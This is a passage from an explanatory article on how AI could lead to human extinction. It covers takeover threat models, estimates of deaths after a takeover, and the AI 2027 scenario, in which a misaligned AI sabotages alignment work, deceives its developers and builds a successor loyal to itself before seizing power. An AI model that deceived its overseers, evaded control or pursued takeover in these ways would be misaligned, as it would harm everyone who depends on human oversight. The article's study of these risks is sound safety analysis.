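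Some think the loss of humanity would itself be a grave harm. Finneron-Burns, for example, considers a future of intelligent machines without people no better than human extinction. She has to explain why human bodies matter if machines can reason, make art and flourish. Drawing on the philosopher Bernard Williams, she answers that it may make no difference from the point of view of the universe whether humans or robots do these things, but it matters to us because we feel kinship with our own kind.

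Critics can reply that people have also used kinship to excuse racism. But people can prefer their own kind without denying that others matter, and parents who favour their own children do not usually wish harm on anyone else's. Johann Frick, another philosopher, argues that humanity is valuable for its own sake because of capacities such as language, moral reasoning and a sense of history. Fanciullo, in *Why prevent human extinction?*, argues against giving humanity a separate value of this kind. Frick's argument also only partly supports preserving the species, since successors might have all of these capacities.

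Uncertainty about whether AIs are conscious is a reason to wait, even for people who would welcome successors. If people survive and later become confident that AIs have good lives, they can still create as many as they like. Under Shiller's argument, every year of waiting is a loss, because the resources that support people could support happier beings instead. But waiting would prevent some of those happier lives, whereas replacing humanity with machines that feel nothing would be a permanent mistake that nobody would be left to notice.

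## If humans lost control, would everyone die?

Losing control and dying out are separate events. After an AI takeover, the AI would decide whether people survived, and it might let everyone live. A war fought with AI weapons could kill everyone while governments were still giving the orders. Humans might also die out through their own choices, such as uploading their minds or having fewer children.

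RAND's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026) describes how humans could lose control without bloodshed. Benjamin Boudreaux, a policy researcher, and Alvin Moon, a mathematician, modelled how AI could erode human agency, meaning people's capacity to set and pursue their own goals. Boudreaux thinks the process could feel like a relief, because decisions would seem to get easier, until AI had shaped every option people could choose from.

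The chance of extinction through takeover is the chance of a takeover multiplied by the chance that a takeover would kill everyone. The latter depends on whether the AI could kill everyone and whether it would have any reason to.

### Could an AI kill everyone?

Moon also worked on the RAND study of AI and extinction led by Michael Vermeer. Vermeer, Lathrop and Moon started from the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, and then tried to disprove it. They examined three threats and defined extinction as the death of every human. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity with pathogens* (2025) quotes the study's conclusions, and Vermeer explains some of the reasoning in Scientific American.

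- Nuclear war: the team found no plausible way for AI to cause extinction with nuclear weapons. The world has more than 12,000 warheads, but people are too numerous and too widely spread for the explosions, the fallout and the nuclear winter to kill them all.
- Engineered disease: the team could not say whether this was a likely route to extinction, but could not rule it out. Some communities would isolate themselves, and the AI would have to reach them while the infrastructure it ran on was losing its human staff.
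- Deliberate overheating of the planet: the team called this a true extinction threat and a possible refutation of its hypothesis, though it was unclear what AI would contribute. Ordinary climate change would not be enough, since people could move towards the poles.

According to the study, an AI would need four things to cause human extinction: the objective of doing so, control over key physical systems, the ability to persuade or deceive people so that they helped it and didn't notice what it was doing, and the ability to keep running without humans to maintain it. Vermeer writes that somebody could plausibly build an AI with all four, perhaps unintentionally.

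Extinction is so difficult because the last small fraction of the population is hard to kill. Vermeer's imagined disease, which killed 99.99% of people, would spare around 100 in a city of a million, or about 800,000 worldwide. To reduce the population to the forecasters' threshold of 5,000, a disease would have to kill 99.99994% of people, and it could not kill anyone it never reached. *Wouldn't AI takeover leave survivors?* quotes a participant in a forecasting tournament who called the difficulty of killing nearly everyone perhaps the most common argument against extinction by AI.

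The survivors would not necessarily be safe. The RAND team notes that a small population left after society collapsed would be far more vulnerable to the next natural catastrophe. It also accepts that a capable attacker might combine several methods, so no single one would have to kill everyone.

### Killing people after winning control

Critics of the RAND study reply that an AI would not need to kill everyone to win. The Netherlands, a country of nine million, surrendered in 1940 after German bombers killed about 1,150 people in Rotterdam. An AI that had gained control in a similar way could then kill people by any means and over as long a period as it liked. The critics also see no reason why a system much more intelligent than the researchers would limit itself to the three threats the study examined.

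This seriously weakens the reassurance that 800,000 survivors seem to offer. An isolated village may outlast an epidemic, but it would be unlikely to survive an AI in control that had decades to find it. Such an AI would also already have much of what the RAND team thought it would need to cause extinction, such as command of physical systems. However, the critics do not show that it would have a motive to look for the village. A complete victory would make extinction easier but remove one motive for it, because people without power are less of a threat than people who are fighting back.

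It might not remove that motive entirely. Soares (2023) argues in *But why would the AI kill us?* that if humanity can build one superintelligence, it could build another, which might be a real rival to the first. Killing people could be simpler than watching them forever. A commenter on the post points out that an AI could run several superintelligent guards for every living person, since they would not need much energy compared with a human body.

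The RAND team also concluded that the three threats it studied would not plausibly cause extinction unless somebody was trying to cause it. That may be true of bombs and diseases, but an AI that ran the world's industry could overheat or dismantle the places where people live as a side effect of building something else.

### Greenblatt's estimate

Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, which the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt wrote in 2025, gives three main reasons why people might die:

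- The takeover itself: killing large numbers of people might help the AI win or keep power, and failed attempts along the way could also kill many. A weaker AI would have more need to do this than an overwhelmingly strong one. Sparing people might sometimes be useful, for example to keep human allies for a while.
- Industrial expansion: AI systems building at enormous speed might boil the oceans or take the biosphere apart for energy and materials. This would kill everyone unless the AI had some motive to prevent it.
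- A wish to kill: an AI might develop preferences about people because they feature so heavily in its training, and satisfy those preferences by killing people or altering them beyond recognition. Greenblatt thinks this unlikely.

Greenblatt's estimate for industrial expansion starts with an 85% chance that the AI would have at least a slight motive to keep people alive. Greenblatt initially puts the chance that a slight motive would not be enough at 20%, but lowers it to 15% because some AIs might care much more. That gives about a 72% chance (0.85 × 0.85) that people are protected and a 28% chance that they are not. Because some AIs might not want to expand quickly, Greenblatt's final estimate is a 25% chance that a high fraction of people die this way and a 15% chance that everyone does.

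The table gives all three parts of the estimate. Every figure assumes that a takeover has already happened.

| Cause of death | Chance that everyone dies | Overall toll, including extinction |
|---|---|---|
| Industrial expansion | 15% | 25% chance that a high fraction die |
| A wish to kill | 4% | 8% chance of many deaths |
| The takeover itself | 5% | 25% of people die on average |
| Total | About 25% | About 50% of people die on average |

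The figures for the takeover itself apply only if industrial expansion does not kill everyone, so the combined chance that everyone dies is about 23%, which Greenblatt rounds to 25%. In the other 75% of cases, about 35% of people die on average, so the average over all cases is 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.35, or 51%. This averages outcomes ranging from almost no deaths to extinction, and is not a prediction that half of humanity would die.

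Multiplying the 25% by an estimate of the probability of takeover gives a much lower probability of extinction. For example, Carlsmith's original estimate of a 5.4% chance that humans permanently lose power by 2070 would imply about a 1.4% chance of extinction.

Greenblatt describes the notes as low-effort and the subject as very speculative. The notes include no calculation to support the step from a 25% chance that industrial expansion kills a high fraction of people to a 15% chance that it kills everyone, though this step matters most for extinction. The estimates have also changed. In the discussion of *But why would the AI kill us?*, Greenblatt gave a 50% chance that an AI takeover would kill more than 99% of people, and a two-thirds chance that it would then kill everyone, for a total extinction risk of about 33%. Greenblatt later lowered the 50% to about 20%, so the chance of extinction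 can be no higher than that. Nobody has observed a takeover, so these changes came from further thought about the same arguments.

Greenblatt's definitions differ from the usual ones. Extinction means that the takeover causes every human to die within 300 years. Death includes uploading people against their will, or changing them into someone very different without their informed consent, but not uploading that they accept. If everyone willingly uploaded, Greenblatt would not call it extinction, even though *Homo sapiens* would be gone. Greenblatt also doesn't count it as a takeover if AI systems acquire power through trade and largely keep their side of the deals, so the 25% doesn't apply to gradual disempowerment when people sell their power voluntarily.

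### What would it cost to spare people?

The central premise of the estimate is that keeping humans alive would cost a dominant AI almost nothing, so even slight concern would be enough. The physical side of this is easy to check. Suppose an AI surrounds the Sun with solar collectors but leaves a gap so that light still reaches the Earth. With the Earth's radius r at about 6,400 km and its distance d from the Sun at about 150 million km, the share of sunlight the AI gives up is:

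πr² / 4πd² = r² / 4d² ≈ 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰

That is less than half a billionth of the Sun's output. Keeping people in shelters could take even less power. A human body uses about 100 watts, so eight billion people need 800 gigawatts, less than a hundred-thousandth of the sunlight that reaches the Earth.

Greenblatt thinks keeping people alive would mainly delay an AI's expansion into space. Because the universe is expanding, an AI that started later would miss some distant galaxies. Moving people into shelters would probably delay it by less than a month, and very likely by less than a year. Either delay would lose it well under a billionth of the resources available in the long run. Preserving the Earth as well would lose it more, but probably still less than a billionth. An AI with only a slight concern for people might therefore keep them alive in shelters while it destroyed the oceans.

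Paul Christiano made a similar argument in reply to Soares, estimating that keeping humans alive would take between a billionth and a trillionth of the AI's resources. A trillionth of humanity's annual income is about $100, and human societies spend far more than that on minor concerns, such as honouring gods that most people don't believe in.

Keeping humans alive could set an AI back much more if it were competing with other AIs. Suppose two rivals each double their industry every month, and one stops for a month to build shelters for people. When it starts again, its rival is twice as large, which could decide a war. Christiano considered conflict of this kind the most likely reason for humanity to die after a takeover. Soares expects less fighting over resources because a single AI may quickly become dominant. In this respect, a very fast takeoff could leave people safer after a takeover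 than a slow takeoff with many evenly matched AIs, though it would give them less chance to prevent the takeover.

Greenblatt gives two more reasons why an AI's slight concern for people might not be enough to save them. An impatient AI might regard a month's delay as a serious loss, even if it made no difference in the long run. An AI might also never get round to saving people. Human organisations are bad at carrying out small tasks that take few resources but are unrelated to their main work, although an AI running a vast industrial project might be better at this.

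A fraction may also be a misleading way to measure what an AI would give up by sparing humanity. If it could reach a billion galaxies, a billionth of its resources would be a whole galaxy, with something like a hundred billion stars. An AI that reserved a fixed share of its resources for minor concerns might give up that galaxy for humanity's sake. But one that looked for the best use of each galaxy would keep it, unless it valued people more than everything else it could do with those stars. Greenblatt's premise holds only if the AI reserves a share. Greenblatt replies that people often do reserve shares in this way, and that even fairly utilitarian people probably wouldn't kill everyone on Earth to gain an extra galaxy.

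### Would an AI care even slightly?

Even if sparing people took few of an AI's resources, it would still need a reason to do so. Yudkowsky, in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight* (2024), compares the fraction of the Sun's light that reaches Earth to $77 of the French businessman Bernard Arnault's $170 billion fortune. Arnault won't give a stranger $77 just because he can easily afford to. Offering to trade wouldn't help if a superintelligence could use the sunlight more productively than people could.

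Yudkowsky accepts that 800 gigawatts would keep everyone alive "if Something wanted to do that to us", so he and Greenblatt disagree mostly about AIs' motives. In *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, an online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares explain why they don't expect AIs to have even a small amount of concern that would help humans.

They argue that kindness is not a single quantity that an AI has more or less of. An AI might act kindly 95% of the time during training for reasons that have nothing to do with wanting people to flourish. Even if it picked up a slight preference for preserving people, its other preferences would interfere. People who want to preserve nature might still remove mosquitoes that kill children, and an AI that wanted to preserve humanity might also want to change some things about it.

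An AI could also interpret a wish for people to be free and get what they want in many ways. It might grant every wish until somebody wished for everyone's destruction. It might count nearly all animals as people and build a paradise for nematode worms, because they are the most numerous. Or it might scan people's brains and leave the copies in a simulation, where the first copy to master the simulation could rule the others forever.

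These examples make a good case that an AI's slight concern for humans would not produce a good future, but a weaker case that everyone would die, because people would still exist in some form in several of them. Soares does not confidently rule out a small future for humanity somewhere, perhaps in an alien zoo, but would not count an altered imitation of humanity as survival. Greenblatt also counts drastically changing people without their consent as death, so their disagreement is only partly about definitions.

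*Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* gives a more hopeful view of survival. It argues that training on human writing, or partly successful attempts at alignment, might give AIs roughly the attitude people would have towards a civilisation of intelligent octopuses. People might not want to give the octopuses much of the universe, but they probably wouldn't let them die out if saving them took almost no resources. This is plausible, though a model can understand human values without sharing them.

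Greenblatt suggests that an AI might also show slight concern because aliens it met later might reward it for having kept humans alive. The trade might even be "acausal", meaning that agents that can never communicate cooperate by predicting what the other would do. When a reader asked how much of the case for slight concern depended on either kind of trade, Greenblatt tentatively guessed about 60%. The 85% is therefore much less solid than it looks, because nobody has evidence that such trading partners exist or that an AI would take them seriously.

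A reader of Greenblatt's post accepted the general argument but put the chance of slight concern for humans no higher than 10–15%, most of it from possible trade with aliens. Using 15% and leaving the rest of Greenblatt's calculation unchanged lowers the chance that people would be protected from industrial expansion from 72% to about 13%. The extinction estimate therefore depends heavily on a judgement about the psychology of AI systems that don't exist yet.

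### Few deaths or nearly everyone?

In 2023, Christiano estimated a 22% chance that AI would take over, made up of 15% for systems that people build and 7% for later systems that AI builds. He gave an 11% chance that most people would die because of a takeover, which implies that about half of takeovers would kill most people. By "most" he meant more than half, so the chance of extinction given takeover could be anywhere up to 50% on these figures. He asked readers to treat his estimates as extremely rough.

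Christiano added a 9% chance that most people would die for other reasons, such as war or terrorism, within ten years of the arrival of AI powerful enough to make human labour obsolete. He put the total chance of an irreversibly damaged future at 46%, which includes a 20% chance that most people die. Most people would therefore still be alive in more than half of the bad futures he imagined.

The researcher John Clark Levin doubts that a takeover would kill an intermediate share of humanity. In 2026 Levin gave a 63% chance that superintelligence would kill less than 1% of people and an 8% chance that it would kill between 1% and 99%. The remaining 29% covers extinction and cases where a tiny number of people survive in something like a zoo. Levin calculates that a takeover would kill about 89% of people on average.

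Levin's average is not directly comparable with Greenblatt's 50%. It follows if cases in which less than 1% of people die are treated as having no takeover. The remaining cases add up to 37%, and if half of humanity dies on average in the middle group, the result is (29 + 8 × 0.5) / 37, or 89%. Greenblatt, however, counts a nearly bloodless seizure of power as a takeover, which may explain some of the difference between the two averages.

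Levin mainly argues that people would not stand by while AI industry made the Earth uninhabitable. They would fight, and either defeat the AI before it became too strong or give it a reason to exterminate them. Levin also points out that societies often limit the damage from a disaster until their defences fail, after which deaths rise steeply. Hospitals keep many patients alive during a pandemic, for example, but far more die once the hospitals are overwhelmed. This pattern is a good reason to doubt that deaths would stop at some moderate level during a long war with a hostile AI. It applies less to an AI that gained control before people realised there was anything to fight.

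Levin supports the all-or-nothing pattern with a comparison to air crashes. Most airliner accidents kill nobody, and about half of the fatal ones kill everyone on board. But passengers share one aircraft, while people live on every continent under very different conditions. The epidemics that followed European colonisation of the Americas were an intermediate case, killing an enormous number of people but leaving many survivors.

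Levin also questions whether a rogue AI would weigh tradeoffs as carefully as Greenblatt's argument requires. Current models often misbehave erratically, and a superintelligence might try to kill people even if doing so was risky and took a lot of resources. This weakens any argument that people will survive because sparing them takes few resources. However, an erratic AI might also be worse at the long, methodical work of finding the last survivors.

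## Which assumptions separate the pathways, and how do the pathways combine?

Estimates of who would survive an AI takeover apply to only some of the six pathways, because the others don't require a takeover. The table compares what each pathway assumes in its usual form. The times are rough, and most pathways have variants that would change an entry or two.

| Pathway | Speed of AI progress | One AI or many | Does alignment fail? | Does coordination fail? | Does anyone intend harm? | Time to extinction | What an observer would see first |
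|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rapid self-improvement | Fast | One, far ahead of the rest | Yes, unless its owners choose to kill | Not necessarily | The AI or its owners | Days to a few years | AI research speeding up inside one company |
| Seizure of power by misaligned AI | Any | Either | Yes | Often | The AI, as a means to its goals | Months to decades | Models deceiving developers or evading limits |
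| Race that ends in war | Any, but more dangerous if fast | Many | Not necessarily | Yes | States, against their enemies | Days to years | Military crises and weapons that fire without human approval |
| Economic displacement | Any | Many | Not necessarily | Yes, over income and property | Nobody | Decades | Wages falling relative to food, energy and housing |
| Gradual disempowerment | Slow is enough | Many | Not necessarily | Yes | Nobody | A decade or more, if at all | Governments relying on AI for revenue and decisions |
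| Gradual replacement | Any | Many | Not necessarily | Not necessarily | Nobody | Centuries through falling births, less through uploading | Very low birth rates or popular uploading |

People who compare takeover scenarios usually start with speed, the number of AIs and alignment. Chin compares catastrophic risks of all kinds along seven dimensions: whether anyone intends the harm, whether the AI succeeds at something harmful or fails at something useful, whether people or AI cause the harm, how many agents take part, whether the causes form a simple chain or a web of feedback loops, whether outsiders suffer, and whether the harm is direct or indirect.

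### The contrasts that matter most

Only the first two pathways normally need alignment to fail. The other four could happen even if every AI system did exactly what its users asked. Someone who thinks companies will solve alignment therefore has good reason to dismiss a robot uprising, but hardly any reason to dismiss a war.

Intent matters most when few people are left, because a hostile AI or a dictator could hunt for survivors in a way that markets and falling birth rates can't. The slow pathways start from more familiar events, but it is harder to explain how the last few thousand people would die.

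The number of AIs has less predictable effects. In *50* (2026), an episode of the AI risk podcast AXRP, forecaster Eli Lifland suggests that rival companies' AIs could help catch a rogue one if they were aligned. If they were all misaligned, Lifland thinks they could probably cooperate against people instead, but isn't sure. Having several companies would at least make it harder for one of them to control everything.

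The last column is less useful than it looks because several pathways begin in the same way. AI doing more AI research is an early sign of rapid self-improvement, but it would also come before most versions of a takeover and could frighten a rival state into an arms race. By the time an observer could tell which pathway was under way, it might be too late to choose a response.

### A combined case: the race ending of *AI 2027*

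The best-known detailed scenario uses most of the pathways at once. Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen and colleagues published *AI 2027* in 2025, after about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people. It has two endings. In the one the authors considered more likely, the race continues and everyone dies:

1. In early 2026, an invented American company called OpenBrain uses AI to make its algorithms improve 50% faster than people could manage alone. Self-improvement has begun.
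2. In early 2027, China steals one of OpenBrain's models. China's leading company, DeepCent, is soon only about two months behind, so the race tightens.
3. OpenBrain builds Agent-4, which is better at AI research than any human. Its training has rewarded success far more than honesty, and alignment fails. Researchers become suspicious when adding random noise to Agent-4 makes it better at some alignment tasks, as if it had been sabotaging them.
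4. In October 2027, a committee of company and government representatives considers the evidence, which is circumstantial. It votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4, largely because DeepCent is so close.
5. Agent-4, running as 300,000 copies at 60 times human speed, designs a successor that serves Agent-4 instead of OpenBrain. China offers major concessions in return for a pause, and the United States refuses.
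6. During 2028, the successor, Agent-5, becomes a trusted adviser to politicians and generals. People lose their jobs but receive generous incomes. By the end of the year, AI-run factories are producing a million robots a month.
7. In 2029, the two countries agree to replace their AIs with a joint one that will serve everybody. Both existing AIs are misaligned, and the new one serves them.
8. In mid-2030, the joint AI finds that people are in the way of its expansion. It kills nearly everyone with biological weapons, and drones kill the rest.

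Steps 1, 3 and 5 come from the self-improvement and misalignment pathways, and the race explains steps 2 and 4 and the refusal in step 5. Step 6 is gradual disempowerment, but it takes only about a year. It also includes economic displacement, though nobody starves because the government shares the new wealth. The scenario also slightly resembles gradual replacement, since the AI later fills the Earth with engineered human-like creatures that approve of everything it does.

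In the scenario, the misaligned AI never escapes from its company. Lifland said on AXRP that an escaped AI would have few chips, might get caught, and would fall behind the AIs that stayed. By staying, it can win over the company and then the government. This makes the takeover very hard to recognise. In 2029 most diseases have cures, poverty has ended, and most people think alignment has succeeded. An observer could not tell whether the AI was patiently seizing power, people were voluntarily handing it over, or alignment had in fact succeeded.

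Changing one step at a time shows that the disaster depends on several things going wrong together. If two of the six committee members who voted to continue using Agent-4 had changed their votes, OpenBrain would have stopped. In the other ending, OpenBrain slows down and switches to a safer way of building AI. Its next AIs are aligned and humanity survives, though a few people may hold enormous power. The authors tried to write a happier ending in which solving alignment took longer than a few months, but couldn't find one they thought politically realistic.

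If instead the race had continued but Agent-4 had been aligned, OpenBrain and the US government would have controlled an obedient superintelligence. That could have led to a dictatorship or a war with China, but not to the extinction in this scenario.

The final step is the least certain. Lifland puts the chance that a misaligned AI would kill everyone at under 50%, and says that many of the authors were close to 50% when they wrote the scenario. By their account, humanity has already lost by the end of 2027, and the AI waits until 2030 only to make sure it can survive without people. If it then kept them alive, steps 1 to 7 would still have permanently disempowered them.

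*My response to AI 2027* (2025) also objects to the final step, and argues that the technology which makes the attacker so powerful should be available to defenders too. Better defences against disease could then leave many people alive. This objection is strong if people still have some AI systems they can trust. In the race ending they have none, because the American and Chinese AIs are both misaligned and have already made a deal. The strength of the objection therefore depends on the "one AI or many" column and, if there are many, on whether any of them are on humanity's side.

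### How the scenario's authors have changed their timelines

AI 2027 has in its title the year its authors considered the single most likely for AGI, but this was never a firm prediction. Their medians, the dates by which they thought AGI had an even chance of having arrived, were later. Kokotajlo's median was 2028 when the scenario came out and had moved to 2030 by the time of Lifland's interview, when Lifland's was about 2035.

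Since then, the forecast dates have moved closer again. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), from AI Futures Project, the nonprofit behind the scenario, moved Kokotajlo's median for the full automation of coding from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Brendan Halstead shortened their timelines slightly in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). They estimated that AI was progressing at 70–90% of the scenario's pace. At 75%, full automation of coding would arrive in mid-2027, only a few months later than in the scenario. These forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows AI development.

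So far, events support *AI 2027*'s account of self-improvement better than its account of a race between governments. The scenario has China's government merging its AI projects and making them a national priority in mid-2026, but the August update found no sign of this. The scenario also gives OpenBrain a lead of three to nine months over its competitors, but by early 2026 several companies seemed to be competing for first place. AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) therefore explores a version in which two American rivals are only one month behind.

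### Why shares of blame need not sum to 100%

If a disaster like this needs the race, misalignment and speed all together, removing any one of them would prevent it. All of the risk could therefore be attributed to each factor, so there is no clear way to divide it among them by percentage.

Suppose that the risk of extinction is 10%. Ending the race would cut it to 4%, solving alignment would cut it to 1%, and slowing the takeoff would cut it to 5%. The reductions are 6, 9 and 5 percentage points, which add up to 20, twice the risk there was to begin with. Nothing is wrong with the figures. They would all be correct if the 10 points consisted of:

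- 3 points from disasters that need misalignment, a race and a fast takeoff
- 2 points from disasters that need misalignment and a race
- 2 points from disasters that need misalignment and a fast takeoff
- 2 points from disasters that need only misalignment
- 1 point from disasters that need only a race, such as a war

Ending the race removes the first, second and last of these, which total 6 points. Solving alignment removes everything except the war. The sum is 20 because it includes the first group three times and the next two groups twice.

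The order in which people act also matters. If they end the race first, that removes 6 points, and solving alignment afterwards removes the remaining 4. If they solve alignment first, that removes 9 points, and ending the race removes only 1. Dividing each group equally among the conditions it needs makes the shares add up, with 5 points for misalignment, 3 for the race and 2 for the fast takeoff. This is a fair way to assign blame, but it would mislead anyone deciding what to do, because the race's share is only 3 points while ending the race first would remove 6.

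People who call the race "most of the problem" and people who say the same about alignment may therefore agree on every probability, and in this example both groups are right.

### Different beliefs, the same total

Two people can also have the same p(doom) for quite different reasons. Growiec and Prettner break it into four steps:

p(doom) = p1 · p2 · (p3 + (1 − p3) · p4)

Here p1 is the probability that transformative AI, which can do every economically valuable task better than people, arrives within a chosen period. p2 is the probability that, if it arrives, it takes over the most important decisions, either by force or because people hand them over. p3 is the probability that, if it takes over, its goals are misaligned from the start. p4 is the probability that an AI that starts out aligned is not corrigible, meaning that it won't correct its goals when they turn out to be harmful. For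 example, its factories might emit a pollutant that nobody knew was dangerous, and it might resist changing its plans.

If all four values are 0.5, the formula gives 0.5 × 0.5 × (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5), or about 19%. The table compares this with two of Growiec and Prettner's other examples. The last two columns show what each total would be if transformative AI had already arrived (p1 = 1), or if developers could guarantee that it was aligned at the start (p3 = 0).

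| Belief | p1 | p2 | p3 | p4 | p(doom) | If the AI has arrived | If it starts out aligned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even odds at every step | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 18.8% | 37.5% | 12.5% |
| The AI is certain to arrive but will probably not take over | 1 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 19.5% | 19.5% | 15.0% |
| It will probably take over but will probably be aligned and corrigible | 1 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 15.2% | 15.2% | 8.0% |

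Although the first two people would seem to agree almost exactly, the arrival of transformative AI would double the first person's estimate and leave the second's unchanged, because the second person had always expected it. A breakthrough in alignment would cut the first person's estimate by a third and the second's by less than a quarter.

Growiec and Prettner chose the values to illustrate well-known people's public estimates, but warn against attributing the values to those people. Their "doom" figure covers permanent disempowerment as well as extinction. The formula assigns no existential risk to a future without an AI takeover, so it leaves out wars and deliberate misuse. Growiec and Prettner accept that the total risk is higher than their analysis suggests.

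### When evidence against one pathway raises another

A pathway can become the main extinction risk just because another has been ruled out. Suppose somebody gives a 6% chance to extinction through an AI takeover, 3% to extinction through war, 1% to extinction through some slower process, and 90% to survival. New evidence then rules out the takeover and has no bearing on the rest. The other three probabilities have to rise slightly so that they still add up to 100%. War rises from 3% to about 3.2%, and survival rises to about 96%. War's share of the extinction risk jumps from 30% to 75%, although extinction through war is hardly more likely than before.

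A development that makes one pathway less likely can also make another more likely. A slow takeoff makes it less likely that a single AI will overpower everyone in a few weeks, but it gives several countries time to build AI weapons and institutions more years to become dependent on AI. Successful alignment makes a violent takeover less likely, but people hand more decisions to systems they trust, which makes gradual disempowerment more likely. Trustworthy systems would also be more useful to a government planning a war.

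Faster AI progress would make almost every pathway more urgent, and cooperation between governments on AI would probably reduce the danger from most of them. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum list five catastrophic risks: takeover by misaligned AGI, misuse of aligned AGI, preventive war, accumulating disruptions that end in collapse, and a gradual transfer of power to AI systems that obey their users. They argue that the five rest on substantially different assumptions, so rejecting one gives little reason to reject the others.

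Whether that is right depends on why someone rejects the pathway. Someone who dismisses misaligned takeover because alignment looks easy should still worry about the other four pathways, but believing that AI will never be very capable is a good reason to dismiss most of the list.

Overlap of this kind matters when people add up risks. If each of five pathways had a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance of at least one would be 25% if no two could happen together, about 23% if they were independent, and only 5% if all five always happened together. The total therefore can't be worked out from each pathway's probability alone.

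### Three doctrines

Most people adopt their assumptions in groups. In *The Three Main Doctrines on the Future of AI* (2026), Amadori, Behrens and colleagues sort expert opinion into three sets of beliefs that tend to go together.

The dominance doctrine holds that superintelligence may arrive soon, that it will give whoever builds it first a decisive strategic advantage, and that the winner will keep control of its AI. The extinction doctrine largely shares the assumptions about speed and power but holds that people will lose control, because alignment research is not on course to succeed in time. In Growiec and Prettner's formula, both doctrines have a high p1, and the extinction doctrine also has a high p2 and p3.

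The replacement doctrine holds that AI will replace people in many or even most of their tasks but leave states, markets and the human species in place. The name is confusing because the doctrine has nothing to do with post-human successors. Its supporters range from those who expect AI to create plenty of new jobs to those who fear mass unemployment, and they usually expect slower progress than the other two groups do. Amadori and colleagues place essays by Sam Altman and Dario Amodei in this group, although both men expect AI to advance very quickly.

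Rapid progress in AI is evidence against the slower versions of the replacement doctrine. It can't settle the dispute between the other two doctrines, because both predict rapid progress. That dispute depends almost entirely on whether people can control a superintelligence, and the only way to test that directly would be to build one.

The bundles don't cover every view. A person could expect slow progress and still fear gradual disempowerment, or expect a war to kill everyone before any superintelligence exists. The extinction doctrine covers both sudden and gradual loss of control, and Amadori and colleagues acknowledge that it includes futures in which people survive. They add that many experts give weight to more than one doctrine. Some who expect a decisive race also expect a serious chance of disaster, and some who fear extinction think a race makes it more likely.

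These beliefs can affect the outcome. A government that accepts the dominance doctrine might take extreme measures to stop a rival's AI programme. If the rival accepts the replacement doctrine, it will see its programme as ordinary industrial policy and the measures as unprovoked aggression. The two could go to war even if neither has misjudged the other's technology.

### Which intervention blocks which pathway?

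| Intervention | Pathways it could block or weaken | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Reliable alignment | Seizure of power by misaligned AI, and most forms of rapid self-improvement | War, deliberate misuse and all the slow pathways |
| An enforceable agreement between states and companies | Race to war, and takeovers that result from haste | Secret projects, and harm from AI that the agreement allows |
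| Limits on automated AI research | Rapid self-improvement | Anything that unfolds over years |
| Guaranteed incomes and wider ownership of land and capital | Economic displacement | Seizure of power and war |
| Human control of laws, budgets and armed forces | Gradual disempowerment, and some accidental wars | A takeover that begins inside a company |
| Protection for communities that refuse uploading or modification | Gradual replacement | Nearly everything else |
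| Shelters, stored food and defences against disease | The last step of a war or an attack with AI-designed weapons | An AI in control that keeps looking for survivors |

Chin similarly matches safety measures to dimensions of risk. Checking who a company's customers are helps against people who intend harm but not against accidents, which call for clear accountability and careful study of past failures. When the risk comes from many interacting AIs, someone has to map how the systems affect one another, because testing each model separately could miss a danger that appears only when they are connected.

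No single measure blocks every pathway in the first table, which is a good reason to combine measures. *AI 2040: Plan A*, a July 2026 proposal with the same authors as *AI 2027*, tries to do this. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), it would delay superintelligence until 2040, force AI companies to be more open, and spread power across more companies and countries. Rodriguez and Cox, who summarise an interview with Kokotajlo for the 80,000 Hours Podcast, describe the aim as roughly a decade of slower development in which to solve alignment, share the benefits and keep power from concentrating in a few hands. If it worked, it would weaken the self-improvement, misalignment and race pathways, and sharing the benefits would help with economic displacement.

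However, some of these measures conflict. Spreading advanced AI across more countries makes a dictatorship less likely but increases the number of competitors who have to keep the agreement. A decade of slower AI development gives researchers time to solve alignment, but during that time everyone else could grow dependent on AI that already works well. The plan would therefore need separate protection against gradual disempowerment, such as laws that ensure people can still run their governments and armies without AI.

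## What do surveys, forecasters and prediction markets say about the most likely pathway?

Most surveys about AI risk ask how likely a catastrophe is, and very few ask how it would happen. Sam Clarke, Alexis Carlier and Jonas Schuett asked how most directly, in a survey published in 2021. They contacted 135 researchers in AI safety and governance, and 75 replied. They asked respondents to assume that an existential catastrophe due to AI had occurred, and to divide 100% probability among five explanations and an "other" option.

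### The 2021 survey

Three of the five explanations involved misaligned AI. In the first, a single system quickly becomes powerful enough to take over the world. The next two came from Christiano's *What failure looks like*, one in which many AI systems seek influence and one in which none do. The remaining two were deliberate misuse of AI and a war made worse by AI.

Respondents as a group did not clearly favor any one explanation. The median answer was between 10% and 12.5% for each of the five, and 20% for "other". But 77% of respondents gave at least one explanation 5% or less, and every explanation had at least one respondent who gave it 70% or more, so the similar medians don't mean that the typical researcher thought all five about equally likely. Respondents also had little confidence in their answers, with a median rating of 2 on a scale from 0 to 6.

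The median researcher gave the three misalignment scenarios a combined 50%, although the medians for the individual scenarios add up to less than 40%. Separate medians can hide agreement about the total. If three researchers each put 50% on a different version of misaligned AI and 0% on the other two, the median for every version is 0%, even though all three put 50% on misaligned AI overall. The survey therefore gives some support to misaligned AI as the leading cause, but almost none to any particular version of it. More than two-thirds of respondents had become less convinced of the single-system takeover since they entered the field.

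The designers later acknowledged several flaws. They defined a catastrophe due to AI as one that people could have avoided by developing, using or governing AI differently. Read literally, this includes a nuclear war in 2050 that an aligned AGI would have prevented if anyone had built one. The explanations also overlapped, since a war fought with AI could end with a misaligned system in charge. Neither economic displacement nor gradual replacement had its own option, so anyone who feared them most had to choose "other".

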